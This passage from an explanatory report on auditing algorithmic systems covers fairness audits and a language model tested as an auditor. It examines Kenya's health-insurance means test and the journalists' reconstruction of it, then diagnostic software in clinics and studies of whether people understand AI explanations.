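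Scores can also reduce the number of cases an audit needs. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated an auditor who examines one case at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each case, the auditor calculates

Λ = log( L(gap above 5 points) / L(gap of 5 points or less) )

L is the highest probability of the answers so far under any pair of group rates with such a gap. The auditor declares a violation when the ratio reaches 16 to 1 and compliance when it falls to about 1 to 5. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, or before the cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

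The models used American census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, and the audits compared women with men. The table gives the average number of cases before the auditor stopped. Log-odds here are the model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities.

| Dataset and measure | True gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
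| Adult census data, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult census data, share of high earners correctly identified | 7.5 points | 2,751, mostly inconclusive | 2,757, mostly inconclusive | 2,512, mostly inconclusive |

A large gap is easy to detect even from decisions alone, but a gap close to the limit may be impossible to settle with any of these outputs. The third measure is also harder to audit because it uses only people who actually had high incomes, which left 3,362 cases in the Adult data. Individual runs vary a lot around the averages. In the first row, the decisions-only audit correctly found a violation in 15 of 20 runs and was inconclusive in five, while using all 4,000 cases gave the right verdict every time.

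The auditors with probabilities or log-odds compared the groups' average scores rather than the decisions. Two groups can have different average scores but equal approval rates if the differences lie far from the cut-off. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat these faster tests as substitutes for comparing decisions, and an auditor should confirm an important result with the actual decisions.

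These studies help settle the earlier disagreement over minimum access. Lighthouse Reports measured unequal treatment in Sweden from past cases without querying the model, so the claim that every audit needs query access is too strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is right about the value of queries for measuring outcomes, since they work on any kind of model and let an auditor test cases that have not yet arisen.

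Casper and colleagues are right about other limits of queries. Queries are poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one file in 10,000, an auditor who sends 4,000 random files has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a failure. Queries also do not reveal which part of a system caused a result, such as the model or a filter that staff added later. Documents and training data can reveal design mistakes, such as predicting cost instead of need. An advocate who wants to know whether villagers fare worse should therefore ask first for more cases, and should ask for the documentation and internals to find out why.

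### Language models as auditors

A language model can send queries and interpret the answers much faster than a person. Liu and Yang tested how well this works by planting flaws in 24 copies of their stroke models and mixing these with the eight originals. Some flaws made the model underestimate the risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without being told which had planted flaws. A program then judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

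Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95 percent interval from 80 to 99 percent. Astra missed only the smallest of the reversals. Most of the flaws were large. The subgroup flaws, for example, lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50 percent into 27 percent.

Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60 percent of those failed. To pass, a reported jump or subgroup difference had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds on average, enough to raise a risk of 50 percent to 56 percent. Liu and Yang then sorted the 655 failures into new categories. In 412 cases the reported effect existed but was too small to pass, and in 79 it held for some patients. They could not find the reported effect in the other 164 cases, 15 percent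 of all the checkable reports.

The remaining 85 percent did not necessarily describe real problems, because Liu and Yang created these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size, so a trivial jump could count as present. Astra also listed more problems per run on the original models (17.3 on average) than on the flawed ones (10.0). When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But in 11 of the 24 runs on original models, the program could not find the first problem listed, so a clinic manager who read only the top item would often worry about a problem that did not exist.

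A script Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and used the same measures in the script and the check. However, Astra's instructions also named the kinds of problem to report, so the test does not show how well Astra would find an unexpected problem.

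For a planned comparison between two groups, an ordinary script or spreadsheet is cheaper than a language model and easier to verify. A language model is more useful for suggesting problems nobody has thought of, provided a program tests each suggestion on the audited model before anyone acts on it.

### When an institution answers auditors differently

All these methods assume that the auditor receives the same answers as the public. An institution that recognises an audit may give better answers during it, and changing only a few can turn a fail into a pass. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators would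 then have seen fewer scams than the public did.

An auditor can guard against false answers by including verification cases, for which it already knows the real answer, perhaps because an applicant has shared a decision letter. If the institution falsifies 5 percent of its answers at random and cannot recognise these cases, 20 of them have a 64 percent chance of exposing at least one false answer. An advice centre can collect such letters at little cost. It should record their dates, because a mismatch may only mean that the institution has updated its model.

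Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit among many other cases. The institution first commits to an answer for every case in a large set. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve a random sample without revealing to the institution which cases it contains. To be confident of passing, a dishonest institution would have to falsify answers throughout the large set, which makes verification cases more likely to expose it. In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It remained very low for a dataset in which the smaller group made up about 8 percent of the cases.

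Other proposals include cryptographic proofs that an institution's answers come from a particular model, and secure hardware that prevents tampering. They usually require the institution's cooperation, so a regulator is better placed than a charity to insist on them. A regulator with the power to inspect logs can also compare the answers given to auditors with the decisions real applicants received on the same day.

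## Testing whether a model fits the place where it is used

A model that makes few mistakes in one place can make many in another. A means test fitted to a survey of market towns may work badly among herders, and software trained on sharp X-rays may fail on blurred ones. Accuracy figures from elsewhere cannot rule this out, so someone has to test the model on local cases.

### The steps in order

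The tester starts by listing the conditions a place must meet for the model to work there. The manual and a description of the training data usually cover some of these conditions, and clerks, nurses and applicants often know the rest. The table applies such a list to the invented means test.

| Condition | Question to ask | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Did the training data include people like those here? | The survey left out nomadic families |
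| Language | Do the questions mean the same in translation? | "Household" becomes "compound", and three families answer as one |
| Records | How old and complete are the facts on file? | The number of children comes from a register several years old |
| Equipment | Do the devices and connections work here? | The form needs a phone signal, so clerks fill it in later from memory |
| Meaning of a feature | Does it indicate here what it indicated in the training data? | A charity has given every family an iron roof |
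| Outcome | What exactly does the model predict? | It predicts spending after the harvest, not in the hungry season |

The formula adds 2,500 to a family's predicted spending for an iron roof. If a charity replaces all the thatched roofs in a flooded district with iron, predicted spending will rise above 8,000 for families there with a motorcycle and fewer than three children, and they will lose the grant although none of them has become richer.

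The tester then draws a random sample of local people and independently finds out their true situation, for instance by asking households to record all their spending for two weeks. Before comparing the results with the model's predictions, the tester and the institution should agree on how much error is acceptable.

Overestimates in one region can cancel out underestimates in another, so the tester should report the direction and size of errors separately for each region, each group, and poor and rich households, with margins of error.

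If the model fails, refitting it to local data is usually the best remedy. Dropping a misleading feature or moving the cut-off takes less work. A model that passes still needs regular retesting, because prices, jobs and equipment change.

### How Kenya sets health insurance premiums

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the national health insurer, the NHIF, in October 2024. Households without a salary must pay 2.75 percent of their income, and at least 300 shillings (about 2.30 dollars) a month. About 83 percent of workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips, so SHA estimates their income with a proxy means test. People answer questions about things such as their roof, toilet, drinking water and radio, often with help from a volunteer health worker, and then receive a bill.

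The method dates from the 1990s, when the World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise it. Developers use a survey of household spending to fit a formula that predicts spending from visible facts, then apply the formula to everyone else. They use spending because people tend to report it more accurately than income.

SHA's version has 43 variables, with separate weights for urban and rural households. It predicts the logarithm of spending per person, which keeps a few very rich households from dominating the calculation. It also means that a radio or a tiled roof multiplies estimated spending by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

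The government published a formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but without the list of variables or their weights. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, that the formula might as well have been in ancient Egyptian.

In August 2025 the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored requested the exact formula, variables and weights. SHA did not acknowledge the request, so the reporters complained to the ombudsman, who ordered SHA to respond. In November 2025 SHA disclosed the formula, the variables and the survey it had used, but not the weights.

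### Rebuilding the model from its training data

The reporters could do without the weights, because anyone with the same data and method can calculate them again. Lighthouse Reports built a reconstructed model with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, and published the results in May 2026. It describes these steps:

1. Obtain the training data. The 2021 Kenya Continuous Household Survey covers about 17,000 households, and most of it was in the statistics bureau's public catalogue. The bureau supplied the missing variables on request.
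2. Match each of the 43 variables to a survey question, or calculate it from several answers.
3. Separate urban from rural households, and set aside 20 percent of each group for testing.
4. Fit the disclosed formula to the other 80 percent.
5. Predict the spending of the households set aside, and compare it with what the survey recorded.

A mimic model learns from an institution's decisions, so it can copy a model's mistakes without revealing that they are mistakes. The Kenyan reconstruction learned from recorded spending instead, so the reporters could also measure its errors. But it leaves out any steps the institution did not disclose, such as cleaning the data or adjusting the final bills.

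Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The reconstruction also accounted for about as much of the variation in spending as a means test in an academic paper that an early developer of SHA's system co-wrote using the same survey.

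### What the reconstruction found

The R-squared, the share of the variation in spending that a model accounts for, was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. A perfect model would score 1, and predicting the average for every household would score 0. Lighthouse Reports notes that these values are typical of proxy means tests in other countries.

The model overestimated the spending of 80 percent of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for only 16 percent. It underestimated the spending of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. Among the poorest 40 percent of households, roughly the share below the official poverty line, the model wrongly placed 39 percent above that group (the exclusion error). Among the poorest quarter, it misplaced more than half.

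The reporters broke the exclusion errors down by group and found that the model was more likely to miss poor households with electricity than those without it. It also missed more of the poor in richer counties, in mostly female households and in households whose head had finished secondary school. Each of these characteristics usually goes with having more money, so it counts against poor households that have it.

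One household in the survey is an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County. They live in a house of brick and iron sheets, drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals for lack of food. The model raised its estimate partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and the head of the household had completed a year of vocational school. It would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount.

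Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) itemises the calculation for a hypothetical Murang'a family with an income of 11,000 shillings a month. A phone adds 2,970 shillings, electricity 2,139 and a radio 1,234, and with all items counted the estimated income is 18,500. At 2.75 percent, the family would pay 509 shillings a month instead of 303. Mud walls add 126 and a concrete floor subtracts 2,338, which looks backwards. This can happen when features overlap, because each weight reflects only what a feature adds to the others. A family that saw this list might reasonably dispute the floor item, but removing it would raise their bill.

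### Why the poorest get the largest overestimates

Two families with the same roof, toilet and radio can spend very different amounts. The formula gives both of them roughly the average for homes like theirs, so it overestimates the poorer one and underestimates the richer one. Statisticians call this pull regression toward the average. For a formula that minimises squared errors, it has a simple size:

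average predicted distance from the mean = R² × actual distance from the mean

Suppose a rural household's log spending is two standard deviations (a measure of typical distance from the mean) below the mean. With an R-squared of 0.46, the model puts such households only 0.92 standard deviations below the mean on average, a gap of 1.08. Assuming log spending has a standard deviation of 0.7, predicted spending is e^(1.08 × 0.7), or about 2.1 times the true amount. A household spending 3,000 shillings per person would appear to spend about 6,400. A household two standard deviations above the mean would appear to spend less than half its true amount. With the urban R-squared of 0.66, the poor household's estimate would still be 1.6 times the true amount.

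The same reasoning predicts the exclusion errors. If log spending follows a bell curve, a model with an R-squared of 0.46 should miss about 37 percent of the poorest 40 percent and 57 percent of the poorest quarter. The reconstruction missed 39 percent of the first group and more than half of the second. Any model of this kind and accuracy would produce similar errors, so SHA's undisclosed weights are unlikely to change them much.

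Surveying more households of the same kind would not help much, because the visible facts reveal so little. Developers could stretch the predictions by dividing each one's distance from the mean by 0.46. The poorest households would then get the right estimate on average, but the typical error across all households would rise from 0.73 to 1.08 standard deviations, and many families near the middle would get worse bills.

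David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had to choose between assessing the poor correctly and assessing the rich correctly, and gave priority to accuracy for the rich. He argued that a rich household will never report that it pays too little, while a poor one that pays too much will appeal. That is reasonable only if appeals are easy and work. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant, used SHA's automated appeal line and got a refusal without a reason. An engineer recalled officials asking whether the model could bring in more money.

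Khaoya had also published lower error rates for a means test developed with Ng'ang'a for the same purpose. The abstract of *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) gave an exclusion error of 25.9 percent for the poorest 40 percent; the reconstruction's was 39 percent.

Part of the difference may come from the definition of "poor". A tester can count households as poor if their predictions fall below a fixed amount in shillings, or count the 40 percent of households with the lowest predictions. In the bell-curve example, the second definition lowers the exclusion error from 37 to 32 percent without any change to the model. The publisher withdrew the paper in May 2026 at its authors' request, so the lower figure is no longer safe to rely on.

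### Two accounts of the consultants' changes

SHA's launch went ahead despite a written warning. IDinsight, a consultancy that examined the system for SHA, reported in 2024 that it was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and Kenyans had been through several economic shocks since it was done. Without new training data, the consultants considered the system "highly likely to miscalculate" contributions.

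They proposed a two-stage replacement. One model would first sort households into low-, middle- and high-income groups, and other models would then place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, if the head of the household was retired or not working, the household would go straight into the band for incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 shillings.

Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that these changes made predictions for low-income households 7 percent more accurate. But when Lighthouse Reports applied the changes to its reconstruction, the share of households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 percent, and more low-income households received bills that were too high.

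IDinsight estimated the 7 percent itself after collecting new data. It said it could not give accuracy values because it had no current nationally representative data. It is unclear whether 7 percent means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier result. The reporters used the 2021 survey and counted households in the correct band. Both results may be right, because changes that suited the people IDinsight surveyed in 2024 could well do worse on a national survey from 2021.

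The fall to 47 percent is the better evidence on whether the changes helped Kenyans as a whole, because its method is public and its data are national. It is not conclusive, because the data were old and the test left out IDinsight's new survey. Running both versions on one recent random sample would settle the question.

Neither result necessarily describes the bills people receive. IDinsight handed over its code days before the launch and told the reporters that improving the model's overall performance was outside its task. SHA's November 2025 reply described the original formula. The telecoms company Safaricom was to help install the changes, but neither it nor SHA would say whether they had installed them.

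### The authority's defence

Two days after publication, SHA responded that the old insurer had treated the poor worse. An informal worker earning 10,000 shillings paid a flat 500, or 5 percent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 percent. This is a strong point, because under the new rules a household with 10,000 shillings should pay the minimum of 300, and it pays more than the old fee only if the model puts its income above about 18,200. However, the old scheme was optional for informal workers, and the new one is compulsory.

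According to SHA figures reported in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026), 92 percent of informal households owe 850 shillings a month or less. SHA assessed 45 percent at 300 to 500 shillings, 47 percent at 501 to 850, 7.1 percent at 1,001 to 3,499 and 0.4 percent above 3,500.

These figures do not show whether the bills are correct. A household of four exactly on the rural poverty line spends about 15,800 shillings a month, so it should owe 434. A household of four on the urban line should owe 791. A bill of 650 is too high for the first household and too low for the second, but both bills count towards the 92 percent. A model whose estimates are too close to the average would also produce bills in a narrow range, with very few high ones.

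Peris Nduta's bill is also among the 92 percent. She washed clothes for a living in Nairobi until she broke her leg, and SHA assessed her at 650 shillings a month. The hospital asked for a full year, 7,800 shillings, before it would operate. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and waited another week for surgery. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that SHA now offers payment in instalments, and that the government pays for households its social protection department has identified as destitute.

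SHA's most relevant technical argument, which Nairobi Leo quotes, is that it groups households into bands and charges everyone in a band its lowest rate. If so, the reconstruction overstates how much households are overcharged. Suppose one band covers bills from 501 to 850 shillings. A household predicted to owe 825 would pay 501. But a household that should owe 303 and is put in this band by mistake would still pay 501. The health worker who registers people in Nairobi says most of her clients owe 650, so the real bands are probably narrower than the ranges SHA published.

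People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) reports that SHA also said some of the questions in the investigation were for future modelling and did not affect current premiums. SHA did not say which ones, although its earlier reply had listed the variables as inputs to the model. Africa Uncensored answered that the statement did not refute its findings and asked again how the model treats low-income households, according to People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026).

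Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its investigation has limits. Its model may differ from the one SHA uses. It used answers collected by trained interviewers, while people registering with SHA fill in the form themselves and may make mistakes or hide possessions. SHA says it takes some values from government databases to prevent this. The reporters also did not compare the means test with other ways of setting premiums. SHA could resolve most of the dispute by measuring the spending of several hundred randomly chosen registered households and publishing the errors by income group.

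The means test was still in use in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). In July, President William Ruto announced plans to abandon means-tested university funding. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that a senator asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old insurer.

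### Comparing means tests with other ways of finding the poor

Other methods also make large errors. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (Maritim et al., 2026) reviews Kenya's earlier attempts to give poor households free health insurance. In a scheme that began in 2014, the labour ministry chose the beneficiaries, and about 65 percent of them came from the wealthiest fifths of the population. Even if that means the top three fifths, choosing beneficiaries at random would have lowered the share to about 60 percent.

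A later scheme, from 2020 to 2022, was supposed to select people centrally, but national data had gaps, so counties took over. They used different methods and often relied on health volunteers with few resources. The lists left out poor households, and people came to distrust the process. Even so, many of the 23 officials, experts and health workers whom Maritim and colleagues interviewed worried about SHA's means test. They feared that it would exclude poor people and miss what communities regard as poverty, and that applicants would manipulate it.

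The best-known direct comparison is *Targeting the Poor* (2012), an experiment by Vivi Alatas and colleagues in 640 Indonesian villages. A proxy means test identified people with low spending somewhat better than villagers did by ranking one another, but villagers were more satisfied with their own rankings. The villagers seemed to have a different idea of poverty, and the researchers found no sign that local elites had distorted the rankings.

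Results from Africa are less favourable to means tests. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle examined nine countries in *A poor means test?* (2018). Standard means tests excluded many people who were not poor, but also many who were. Paying everyone the same amount, or using a simple scorecard of household members, reduced poverty about as much.

Suppose a programme has 400,000 shillings for 1,000 households, of which 400 are poor. If it uses a means test with an exclusion error of 39 percent to select 400 households and gives each 1,000 shillings, it reaches 244 poor households and leaves 156 with nothing. If it instead gives all 1,000 households 400 shillings each, every poor household gets something, but together the poor households receive only 160,000 shillings instead of 244,000.

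People without health insurance may go untreated, which is a reason to make eligibility broad. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2022) recommends broad eligibility and a mix of methods for deciding who qualifies. A means test could add households to a list of people who get free cover because they are old or disabled, or because their community nominated them. A mistake by one method would then matter less. Using a means test alone to set a bill for nearly every informal household is harder to justify, because the errors are largest for the people least able to pay.

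### Testing diagnostic software in clinics

A clinic manager faces a similar problem when a vendor offers software that detects disease. In Thailand, nurses in 11 clinics used a Google program to find eye damage caused by diabetes. The program had matched specialists in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that some nurses had to take photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and that the program rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

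Such failures don't appear in accuracy figures that count only usable images. Suppose a program rejects 21 percent of patients' images and finds 90 percent of the disease in the rest. If nobody follows up the patients whose images were rejected, and they are as likely to be ill as the others, the program finds only 71 percent of the disease among all patients.

How common the disease is matters as much as image quality. Suppose X-ray software flags 90 percent of people with tuberculosis and 20 percent of people without it. The table shows what happens among 1,000 people in two places.

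| Place | People with tuberculosis | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chest clinic | 200 | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Village screening day | 10 | 9 | 198 | 4% |

The software performs identically in both places, but in the village 198 healthy people would need a further test, and some might have to travel far for it.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) reviews the use of medical AI software in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana. In two early Tanzanian studies, the tuberculosis software CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.84. The researchers who tested it called for further work on practical and ethical questions, and Brown and Yamoah argue that later programmes have not always done this work. At three Zambian health facilities between 2021 and 2023, different software matched radiologists in reading chest X-rays.

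Clinics often use the tuberculosis software because they have no radiologist, so a patient may go home before anyone checks the result. Brown and Yamoah say that patients are not told that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. They infer this from published documents and did not observe clinics or interview patients, so practice may be better in some places. Their main point still holds, because a study of accuracy does not show what happens to a patient whom the software wrongly clears.

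*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study. The tool took Kenyan treatment guidelines into account. A clinician always made the final decision, so the study provides little evidence about software that works alone.

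A manager can test software before relying on it:

1. Run it silently for a month. The software reads every image, but staff treat patients as they did before.
2. Count every patient, including those whose images failed and those who came during a power cut.
3. Give a laboratory test to everyone the software flags and to a random sample of those it clears.
4. Compare the errors by clinic, machine, age and HIV status, since tuberculosis often looks different on the X-rays of people with HIV.
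5. Choose the score that triggers a further test according to how many such tests the clinic can carry out.

People are most tempted to skip the third step, because testing apparently healthy patients costs money, but without it the manager can't estimate what share of tuberculosis cases the software finds. Suppose the software flags 235 of 1,000 patients, and 45 of those flagged have tuberculosis. The clinic then tests 153 of the 765 cleared patients, one in five, and finds one case. This suggests about five cases among all the cleared patients, so the software found roughly 45 of 50 cases, or 90 percent. An estimate based on a single missed case is very uncertain, so clinics that use the same software should pool their results.

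### Watching for change

Even a good local test goes out of date. In the invented means test, 20 percent of applicants owned motorcycles when the developers fitted the formula. Each motorcycle adds 3,000 to the prediction, so if cheap loans raise ownership to 40 percent, the average prediction goes up by 600, even though families who bought one on credit may be no richer.

An institution can notice early that a model no longer fits by comparing current applicants with the training data every few months. A large change in the share of people who own a particular item is a reason to measure spending again in a new sample. The comparison costs almost nothing, but it misses cases where the features stay the same and their relation to spending changes. A drought can halve a farmer's income without altering the roof, the radio or the toilet, so the institution also needs to measure spending in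 a small random sample every year, whatever the comparison shows.

The Kenyan reconstruction cannot detect such changes, because its test households came from the same 2021 survey as its training data. It measures how well the formula fitted Kenya in 2021, and the fit in 2026 may be worse. The formula may now charge too little where incomes have risen with prices, while families who have lost work are likely to pay too much.

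People outside the institution can track appeals, missed payments and patients whom hospitals turn away, preferably broken down by district and premium band. By the end of March 2026, SHA had registered 30.13 million people, according to allAfrica, but only 4.78 million were active contributors. The register included 4.2 million members with formal jobs and 12.6 million from the informal sector. If nearly all the formal workers were paying, because employers deduct the money from their wages, only about 0.6 million informal members, or one in twenty, were paying.

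People may also stop paying because they distrust SHA or because their local hospital has not been paid. If SHA published the share of households that pay in each premium band and county, advocates could see whether households stop paying mainly where the model is most likely to overestimate their income.

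## Finding out whether people understand and can use the explanation

An explanation can accurately describe a well-tested model and still fail because the person who receives it misreads it or cannot act on it. People who write explanations already know what they mean, so they are bad judges of whether others will understand and be able to use them. An institution or advice centre has to test an explanation on people like those who will receive it.

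### Five measures, from weakest to strongest

The invented means test is a convenient example because its arithmetic reduces to one rule: the office refuses households that have an iron roof, a motorcycle and fewer than three children. The table lists five ways to test whether applicants have understood this rule.

| Measure | What to ask | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking it | "Was this explanation clear?" | People are polite, or like a friendly tone |
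| Repeating it | "Why did the office refuse this family?" | People can recite a sentence they don't understand |
| Predicting the next output | "Would a family with an iron roof, a motorcycle and four children get the grant?" | People can guess, or always give the commoner answer |
| Spotting a wrong output | "Is this decision right?" | People who distrust everything catch every error |
| Acting on it | "What would you do now?", followed by a check that it works | Success may come from luck or a helpful relative |

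*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three measures in one experiment. Participants were 200 graduates in the UK and the US, who saw graphs of wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. One peak or dip in each line determined its class, and coloured shading was meant to show where to look. Depending on the participants' group, 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the shading covered the right stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted the class of 20 new lines.

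| Shading in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Random guessing would get 50 percent of the predictions right. More correct explanations helped, but not at every step. The difference between 100 and 85 percent correctness was too uncertain to interpret, and going from 70 to 55 percent made no meaningful difference because people were already close to guessing. Even with perfect shading, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Among those 23 participants, 12 named the real rule, nine named a wrong one and two said they had found no pattern. People can therefore predict well without being able to name the rule, so it is worth testing both.

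Ratings were the least informative measure. In the group with 55 percent correct shading, 37 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although none of them got more than 15 predictions right. In the group with perfect shading, 59 percent agreed. The task was abstract, the simulated AI never made a mistake and every group received some explanation, so these figures won't apply to a refusal letter. But they are a good reason to do more than a fidelity test or a satisfaction survey.

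People can score well on a prediction test without understanding the explanation if most of the answers are the same. When an office refuses 80 percent of applicants, someone who always answers "refused" will be right 80 percent of the time, so a test should contain equal numbers of each result. A test of whether people can spot errors needs to count both the wrong outputs they reject and the right outputs they accept, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error without being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

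Acting successfully is closest to the purpose of an explanation, but it depends on more than understanding. An applicant may know which entry is wrong but lack the bus fare to go and correct it. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, argue that what an explanation achieves depends partly on its audience's resources. Some people will understand an explanation and decide to do nothing. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who studied family-planning advice in India, count an informed refusal as a legitimate outcome. A tester should therefore ask both whether people acted and whether they could have.

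### Whom researchers have tested

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from people in rich countries. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to 2022 that tested explanations of AI decisions on people. The authors' summary, *Understanding AI outputs* (Carman and Peters, 2024), reports that 48.1 percent of the studies did not report where participants came from. Of the rest, 81.3 percent tested only people from Western, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and 8.4 percent (about nine studies) tested only people from elsewhere.

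Testing only Americans is acceptable if the researchers draw conclusions only about Americans. But about 70 percent of the studies that reported where participants came from extended their conclusions to "users" or "people" in general. Of 34 earlier reviews of the field, two commented on the Western samples and one on the overgeneralisation.

The omission may matter because people in different cultures explain behaviour differently. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain a person's actions by their beliefs or character, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned roles, rules and circumstances. Many explanation tools describe software as if it had a mind, as in "the classifier thinks you have flu". Peters and Carman suggest that people in collectivist cultures may prefer wording that refers to the task or the diagnostic criteria. They found no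 study that tested this, and they warn that dividing the world into two kinds of culture can stereotype people. Wording based on rules is probably better for an aid office anyway, because it describes more accurately what a model does.

*Making AI Explainable in the Global South* (Okolo, Dell and Vashistha, 2022) reports a late-2021 search that found only 16 papers on explainable AI in poorer countries, most of them about India. Thirteen applied a technical method, three involved people from the communities concerned, and only one team had tried to put its system into use.

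User studies of explanations also rarely include people with disabilities. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) examined 79 studies that tested explanations on users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly colour blindness, and one included people who reported a visual impairment. Yet LIME and SHAP, the methods these studies tested most often, usually present their results as charts.

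### What health workers saw in a jaundice app

*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of misreadings in a low-resource setting. The researchers interviewed 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, India, women with a few weeks of medical training who visit families at home. Each worker used a tablet app to photograph a yellow baby doll. The app then announced moderate or severe jaundice and showed two explanations. The researchers had chosen each result in advance instead of using a real model.

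One screen imitated LIME. It showed the photograph next to a copy that marked the body parts supporting the result in yellow and the rest in grey. The other screen imitated SHAP, with one copy each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice, all covered in yellow and green squares. The researchers had already removed red because local staff warned that workers would read it as danger.

All 35 workers struggled. Their most important mistake was thinking that the marked parts showed where the baby had jaundice, rather than what the app had supposedly relied on. Some thought the copies showed different babies, or one baby getting sicker. Some took grey to mean a lack of blood, and another took it to mean dark skin. Only one worker could use the colour scale. Many read −0.000010 as 10. When a later version gave the app's confidence as 95 percent, one worker thought this was a body temperature.

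The researchers tried pink, then no colour, with circles and short labels. A few workers came closer to the intended meaning. Most still saw symptoms, and one thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle.

Many workers treated the app's result as a measurement, like the reading on a thermometer. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt themselves rather than the app. They still wanted explanations, to learn from and to convince families, so a survey that asked only whether they wanted explanations would have made the app look like a success.

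The researchers did not test the workers on deliberate errors, so the interviews don't show how often workers would accept a wrong diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the problem was the drawings or the whole idea of scoring body parts. But workers with an average of 14 years in the job misread both screens, so a clinic manager should not expect patients to do better with similar charts.

In an earlier study, *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) sent 21 health workers a short video about an app that diagnoses pneumonia and interviewed them by phone. The video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes. Workers often assumed the app knew more than they did, but also believed they would notice an error. They usually planned to rerun the app until it gave the diagnosis they expected. This would overturn some wrong results, but also any correct result that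 surprised them.

### What people ask about

Feature scores may not answer the questions people have. Effoduh spent 20 months in several African countries talking to people who used AI tools, and describes some of them in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (2024). Kenyan herders used software that judged the health of cattle from photographs. It often classed their lean local breeds as undernourished, and its template for a healthy weight resembled that of larger Western breeds. The herders suspected that the software did not suit their animals but could not confirm it. Currency dealers in Nigeria wanted to know who had built their forecasting app so that they could tell customers who asked where the forecasts came from.

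These questions are about where a model comes from and whether it fits the place. A list of the features that raised or lowered one score doesn't answer them. The Germans who asked their credit bureau why moving house should count had a similar problem. An explanation for people in a new region should therefore probably include a sentence on whose data was used to build the model, such as "The formula comes from a 2021 survey that included few herding families."

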